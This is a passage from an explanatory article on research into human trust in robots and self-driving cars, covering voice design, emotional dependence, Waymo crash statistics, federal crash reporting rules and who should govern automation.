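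Ye and Robert tested the same two kinds of fairness in a separate experiment on cooperation, published in March 2026. According to the abstract in Hindi's *Focus on AI* (2026), 372 people in the United States took part in the online, video-based experiment, which had a two-by-two design. Both kinds of fairness promoted cooperation by making people feel that the robot shared their values, but fairness did not significantly increase cooperation through a sense of duty to obey. People who thought the robot was effective were much more likely to feel both shared values and a duty to obey, though this correlation does not show that perceived effectiveness caused either feeling.

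Fair treatment may matter more for robots than for human guards. Marketing researcher Valentina Pitardi said in a SKEMA interview (*Pr. Valentina Pitardi*, 2025) that people are generally less willing to follow instructions from robots than from humans, largely because being told what to do by a robot feels less fair. An explanation could reduce that disadvantage, much as an early explanation helped passengers trust a self-driving car.

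A robot can be courteous and consistent and still be wrong. If it mistakes an employee for an intruder, it may still explain the rule clearly and apply it the same way to everyone it misidentifies. The person it stops needs a way to challenge the decision, and the robot's owner needs to know how often it makes such mistakes. Whether a robot should be watching people there at all is a separate question.

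### Simulated robots and physical ones

The people in Ye and Robert's study saw the security robot only on video, and the warehouse robot existed only on a screen. In a 2026 paper in Science Robotics, Robert, Esterwood, Ye and Ruijia Guan argue that researchers should ask when, where and for whom virtual robots are valid substitutes for physical ones, rather than whether they are valid in general.

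Some studies have found that people consider a physically present robot more useful or engaging than a virtual one, while others have found little difference. Robert told Hindi (2026), in *Do robots need bodies?*, that this inconsistency "suggests we do not understand why embodiment matters". The researchers argue that a physical robot may be essential for studying handoffs, movement through shared space or physical risk, while a virtual one may be enough for verbal cues, persuasion and general social impressions. Robert was cautious about the second group, saying "We really do not know yet". He also argued that simulation allows larger and more diverse samples and lets institutions with little money take part.

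Robert and his co-authors have a stake in this argument, since much of their own evidence comes from simulations. The picture with the story on University of Michigan Robotics' *Human-Robot Interaction* page shows a simulated warehouse with a robot arm, a serial-number display and a score. The argument is still sensible, and it supports using the virtual warehouse to compare spoken repairs, because people may judge "I'm sorry I got the wrong box" in much the same way on a screen as in a real warehouse, whether they read or hear it.

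The virtual warehouse is less suitable for studying trust in robots whose failures could hurt someone. Participants lost time and points when the robot made errors. A real arm that drops a heavy box could break someone's foot, and there is little reason to assume an apology would work the same way afterward. Ye and Robert's videos have a similar weakness, because cooperating is easy when the guard is on video and can't detain the viewer.

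Independent researchers wrote in Fortune (2026) that they had 50 people talk and make joint decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. Pepper sometimes gave good advice and sometimes interrupted or pressed illogical suggestions. It gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some participants and stayed still with others. The researchers measured participants' brain activity, levels of the hormone oxytocin and reported trust, as well as the robot's influence on their decisions. Pepper's errors made people more suspicious, especially when it was expressive.

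This fits the comparisons in the 2021 experiment in which a human appearance hurt, but it can't validate the virtual warehouse, because the task, errors and robot were all different. A direct test would use the same boxes, errors and apologies with a real arm and a simulated copy of it. It should also count how often people accept a wrong box without checking, because a questionnaire could miss that overtrust.

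## Humanlike design, safety evidence and public rules

A designer can make people trust a car more without making it drive any better. The car's voice is an easy place to start.

### Matched voices and car personalities

Qiaoning Zhang of Arizona State University, working with Yang and Robert, led *Voice Similarity and its Impact on Cognitive and Affective Trust* (2025), a study of self-driving cars that sound like their drivers. More than 300 US drivers watched six short online videos of a car explaining its actions aloud as it drove. After each video, they rated their cognitive trust (the belief that the car is smart and reliable) and affective trust (an emotional bond with it).

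The University of Michigan School of Information's *Sound familiar?* (2025) reports that a voice of the driver's own gender raised both kinds of trust if it fit traditional gender roles, and mainly affective trust if it didn't. A voice close to the driver's age also raised mainly affective trust. The story gives no effect sizes, so these gains could be large or very small.

Either way, the extra trust is a response to the voice, not the driving. A man who hears a man's voice has no better reason to rely on the brakes than a woman who hears the same voice. Robert commented fairly neutrally that the results "reveal how societal stereotypes shape AV design", while Zhang suggested that more personal voices could make people comfortable trusting the cars. Yang called building trust crucial for public safety, which holds only if the cars deserve that trust.

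*The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) cites an argument from earlier research that people may keep trusting a system for emotional reasons even when their own assessment of it gives them reason not to. In an older experiment by Rabindra Ratan and colleagues, a more personal car voice led to more accidents, according to *Strong interactions with voice-guided vehicles do not result in safer driving* (2016).

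Personality is a less clear case. Zhang, Esterwood and colleagues (2019), in *An Automated Vehicle (AV) like Me?*, a paper Robert co-wrote, showed 443 licensed US drivers four videos from the front seat of an AV. The car drove normally or aggressively, in sun or in snow. After each video, participants rated the car's safety from 1 to 5. They also rated its personality on the "Big Five" traits that psychologists use to describe people, having already rated their own. The researchers split drivers and cars into high and low scorers on each trait and compared the average safety ratings. Three traits mattered:

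| Trait | Car high, driver low | Both high | Both low | Car low, driver high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 2.81 | 2.64 | 2.55 | 2.32 |
| Agreeableness | 2.76 | 2.65 | 2.50 | 2.40 |
| Emotional stability | 2.69 | 2.70 | 2.47 | 2.46 |

Drivers didn't need to have a trait themselves to value it in a car. One sentence in the paper reverses the agreeableness result, but the paper's table and summary agree with each other. Extroversion and openness to experience made no significant difference. All twelve averages are below 3, the neutral point, so even the best-rated cars didn't strike people as especially safe.

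Robert told Michigan Public that people want these three traits "irrespective of their own personality", which makes designing the cars much easier. The study can't quite support that, because nobody gave the cars a personality. Participants inferred one from the driving and then rated the safety of the same driving. For example, Robert said people might see a car that fails to slow down on an icy road as emotionally unstable or inconsiderate, but they would presumably also see it as unsafe.

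A manufacturer who wants a car to seem conscientious may only need to make it drive carefully, and then the trust would be deserved. A soothing voice would be a cheaper way to create a similar impression. Robert told NPR in July 2025, "Imagine if your autonomous vehicle was neurotic," and said nobody would be happy with that trait (Hindi, 2025, *Robert: People love confident robots, but relate more to anxious ones*). But a car that can't read the lane markings shouldn't sound confident.

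### Emotional dependence

Robert was already uneasy about humanlike machines in 2018. He said on Michigan Public's *The benefits and pitfalls of making robots act more like humans* that designers build them because research shows that the more human a robot looks and acts, the more people trust it. He added that everyone was trying to find out whether they could do it, but said, "I don't think anyone is thinking about should we do it".

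By December 2025, Robert was commenting on chatbots. When the New York Times asked why they call themselves "I", he answered that users' dependence "is problematic" but also "good for business", according to *Robert: Humanlike chatbots are good for business, but risky for users* (Hindi, 2025). Hindi adds that people who see a chatbot as a companion can develop more trust than the technology can support, a warning that follows naturally from Robert's answer.

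Some experimental evidence supports the idea that such details matter. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* describes an experiment in which young adults trusted a customer-service chatbot more when it used words such as "I" and "me" and paused before replying. The experiment tested these two changes together, so it can't show how much of the effect was due to the pronouns.

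Robert went further in an undated interview with Imaginize.World. He mentions ChatGPT, so it took place after November 2022, and a companion page, *Humans and Robots Together Today and in the Future*, was online by December 26, 2025. He said that intimacy between people and technology, both emotional and sexual, is the "next frontier", and that if he wanted someone to use a self-driving car, he would design it to form an intimate relationship with them. He thinks voice assistants such as Siri are gentle so that people will let their guard down. He also said that deep reliance on a technology "can only come" through such relationships and emotional dependence, "for better or for worse". That claim is too strong, because people rely on elevators every day without having any feelings about them.

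His examples of harm are more convincing. When a manufacturer phases out a robot that someone has bonded with, the loss can feel like the death of a pet or a loved one. Robert worries most about children, young adults who have withdrawn from their peers, and isolated older people, whom he considers the main market for robotics. He says a machine that agrees with everything its owner thinks would be "the next step of the echo chamber". Still, he doesn't reject such machines outright, and he wondered whether a bereaved spouse might be better off with a chatbot based on the dead partner's personality than alone.

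These warnings are in slight tension with his research, which looks for things that make people trust machines and usually treats more trust as the better result, but they don't contradict it. The finding that a matched voice raises trust could equally help a company that wants dependent customers or a regulator who wants to protect them. Robert's studies would support his warnings better if they measured the harm. He told Imaginize.World that researchers ask people how they would feel if someone took their robot away. The voice study would have been much more informative with a similar question and a test of overtrust.

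Dependence also matters less with a self-driving taxi than with a companion robot. The owner of a discontinued robot can suffer even if it always worked perfectly. A nervous passenger who relaxes because of a friendly voice is harmed only if the car drives badly, so the cars' safety matters a great deal.

### Three obstacles to measuring safety

The obstacles that Robert listed in his 2019 safety essay were the measure, the reporting rules and the definition of an AV.

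The usual measure of safety was the number of miles a vehicle travels before an accident. Robert cited an estimate that the average US driver goes about 165,000 miles, or ten years, between accidents. Google claimed in 2012 that its AV had gone more than 300,000 miles without one. This is weak evidence that the AV was safer than a human driver, even though the distance is nearly twice the average.

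At one crash per 165,000 miles, an average driver would have about 1.8 crashes in 300,000 miles. If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, and the chance of having none is

*P(no crashes) = e^(−300,000/165,000) = e^(−1.82) ≈ 0.16*

So a car no safer than average would still have about a 16% chance of covering 300,000 miles without a crash, assuming comparable roads and reporting. Google would have needed about 495,000 crash-free miles to bring that chance down to 5%. The result also depends on what counts as a crash. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, gives a national rate for 2022 of 3.3 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average car would have a 37% chance of covering 300,000 miles without a police-reported crash.

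Deaths are much harder to compare. Robert put US road deaths in 2017 at 40,000, and Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, which means one death per 80 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death before luck became an unlikely explanation. Robert was therefore right that one or two deaths could transform a small fleet's record. He cited a RAND report that estimated it would take roughly ten years to gather adequate data.

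Robert complained that reporting requirements varied between states, and that federal rules didn't make companies disclose whether their cars had driven in bad weather, in dense traffic or at night. As a result, a million miles on empty, sunny roads could look as impressive as a million in the rain.

Defining AVs to exclude Tesla's Autopilot removes many deadly crashes from the AV record. Including it might mean also including other cars with level 2 or 3 automation, which Robert thought would almost certainly make the AV record look better.

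### What robotaxi data now show

Seven years later, there is a reasonable answer for one company, Waymo. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared level 4 vehicles with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

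The researchers had to make AV crashes comparable with human drivers' crashes, because AV companies must report scrapes that a human driver would not report to the police. They judged that only 22% of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged were serious enough for a police report, according to Carrier Management (2026). Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to figures in Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*.

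At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 crashes. Luck could easily explain Google's clean 300,000 miles, but it can't plausibly explain a gap of 139 crashes. The comparison is still open to doubt because Waymo didn't drive on freeways during the study period, and its cars often travel empty, which lowers the number of people a crash can injure, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out. The crashes also date from July 2021 to December 2024.

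Waymo's own figures are newer and much larger. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% lower, which implies about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. In a September 2026 statement, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That number is an estimate, and Waymo concedes on its methodology page that no perfect comparison exists.

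Some doubts remain even if all these figures are right. Gizmodo's *Maybe We Should Pump the Brakes*, which predates the IIHS study, objected that Waymo employees had co-written much of the evidence and that companies disclose little about how often remote staff step in. The IIHS study largely resolves the first objection, although it relied on Waymo for mileage. Gizmodo also cited a study in which automated vehicles generally had fewer accidents than human-driven ones, but had 5.25 times the accident rate at dawn and dusk and nearly twice the rate when turning. Waymo replied that its cars drive at all hours.

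An average can look good even if a car does badly in some conditions. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison gets much snow, so the data give a passenger in Phoenix good reason to relax but don't show how the car would handle a Detroit winter.

### Reporting is still the weak point

Robert's complaint about reporting has held up best. A US federal order, the Standing General Order, now requires companies to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to the Department of Transportation, it covers automated driving systems and level 2 driver assistance separately. This addresses much of his concern about Autopilot, because researchers can count robotaxi crashes without including those that involved driver assistance.

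Most companies don't disclose how many miles their vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). For now, the claim that robotaxis are safer therefore applies only to Waymo's. About a quarter of the reports were unusable for the IIHS study because they were duplicates or described incidents that happened off public roads or weren't true crashes. IIHS wants a standard national system that records both crashes and mileage.

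The current version of the order took effect on June 16, 2025. Consumer Reports objected that it no longer requires companies to report a level 2 crash just because the car was towed. Companies must still report a crash if someone dies or goes to the hospital, if an airbag deploys, or if the car hits a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. The change removes some evidence about the cars in which overtrust is most dangerous.

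In 2026 NHTSA proposed to extend and modify its data collection, with comments due by June 25, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*. Consumer Reports called mandatory incident reporting essential in its response, *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

### Who should decide

Even with better data, a city would still have to decide whether it wants these machines. In the interview, Robert complained that Americans never had a public debate about self-driving cars, which "just popped on the street". He wants open discussion of how people would like to use such technology, and a lobby to represent citizens. Corporations lobby on technology, he said, but citizens have no strong counterpart to the patient advocates in healthcare. He exaggerates a little, since Consumer Reports does advocate for citizens on cars. But its objection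 didn't stop the weaker reporting rule, which fits his view that citizens lack a strong advocate.

Robert would leave many decisions to local votes. A city could refuse driverless taxis, for instance, and he thinks jobs are a bigger argument for doing so than safety. That is a legitimate choice, but it could mean more injury crashes. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77, so a city that replaced 10 million robotaxi miles with average human driving could expect about 31 more. No public data show how often taxi drivers in particular crash, so the actual increase from keeping them might be larger or smaller.

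Robert's other example is security robots. His experiment with Ye was about how such a robot should treat people, but here he discusses whether it should be on the street at all. He said it would need only a camera and a way to report crimes, not weapons. Someone walking down a dark alley might feel safer beside it, but many residents of the same neighborhood might feel watched by the authorities. He thinks people would accept a trade-off in which the robot reports a murderer but not an undocumented immigrant minding their own business.

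He also said that nobody should expect privacy in public under US law, which oversimplifies the law. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in phone records that trace their movements over time. A robot that films the same streets every night could build a similar record.

Robert argues that software makes decentralization easy, in response to the usual objection that local rules create a patchwork. In his example, one city can vote to stop its robots from identifying undocumented people, and another city five miles away can vote to allow it. This is plausible for the machines, since robotaxis already operate in defined service areas and a company can change a robot's settings at the city line.

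Robert suggests that anyone who dislikes a city's policy can stay out of that city, but someone who cleans offices five miles away may have no choice. In his own example, undocumented immigrants have the most to lose, but they generally can't vote and so would have no say. Cities may also lack the power he wants to give them. After driverless cars killed animals in San Francisco, the city supervisor Jackie Fielder had to ask California lawmakers to let residents vote on the cars, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*.

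A patchwork of rules does the most harm to reporting, as Robert's 2019 essay shows. It makes sense to collect crash and mileage data under one national standard and let cities or states use it when they decide what to allow. Robert seems open to something like this, since he also called for a national policy, but he didn't say which level of government should make which decisions.

Another common objection is that rules hold back innovation, and Robert concedes too much to it. He said that Europe is "almost a generation behind" in AI because its good privacy laws limited the data available, while the US and China made data widely available. The timing doesn't fit this explanation very well. The EU's main privacy law took effect in 2018, when the companies with the most user data and computing power were already American and Chinese. The law also binds American companies that serve Europeans.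 China passed its own broad privacy law in 2021 and remained close to the lead in AI, while many countries with looser rules have no leading AI company. Privacy law may well have slowed European developers and raised their costs, but investment, computing power and the size of the home market are at least as likely to explain the gap.

Robert would also spend national or even global research money on studying when AI and robots do good and when they do harm. Emotional dependence looks like the best topic to fund, because there is no obvious federal equivalent of the crash-reporting system, flawed as it is, for people who become attached to a chatbot.

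Robert wants society to decide early what it will never automate. For example, he thinks a person should always tell a patient face to face that they have cancer. People used to dismiss worries about self-driving cars by saying that the cars would never work, and he warns that if limits on automation depend on what the technology can do, "we're always going to be late". The robotaxi figures support this warning, but they also show the risk of deciding early, when there is little evidence. A city that banned driverless cars in 2019 because nobody could show they were safe would have had a fair reason at the time, but would have needed to reconsider the ban by 2026.
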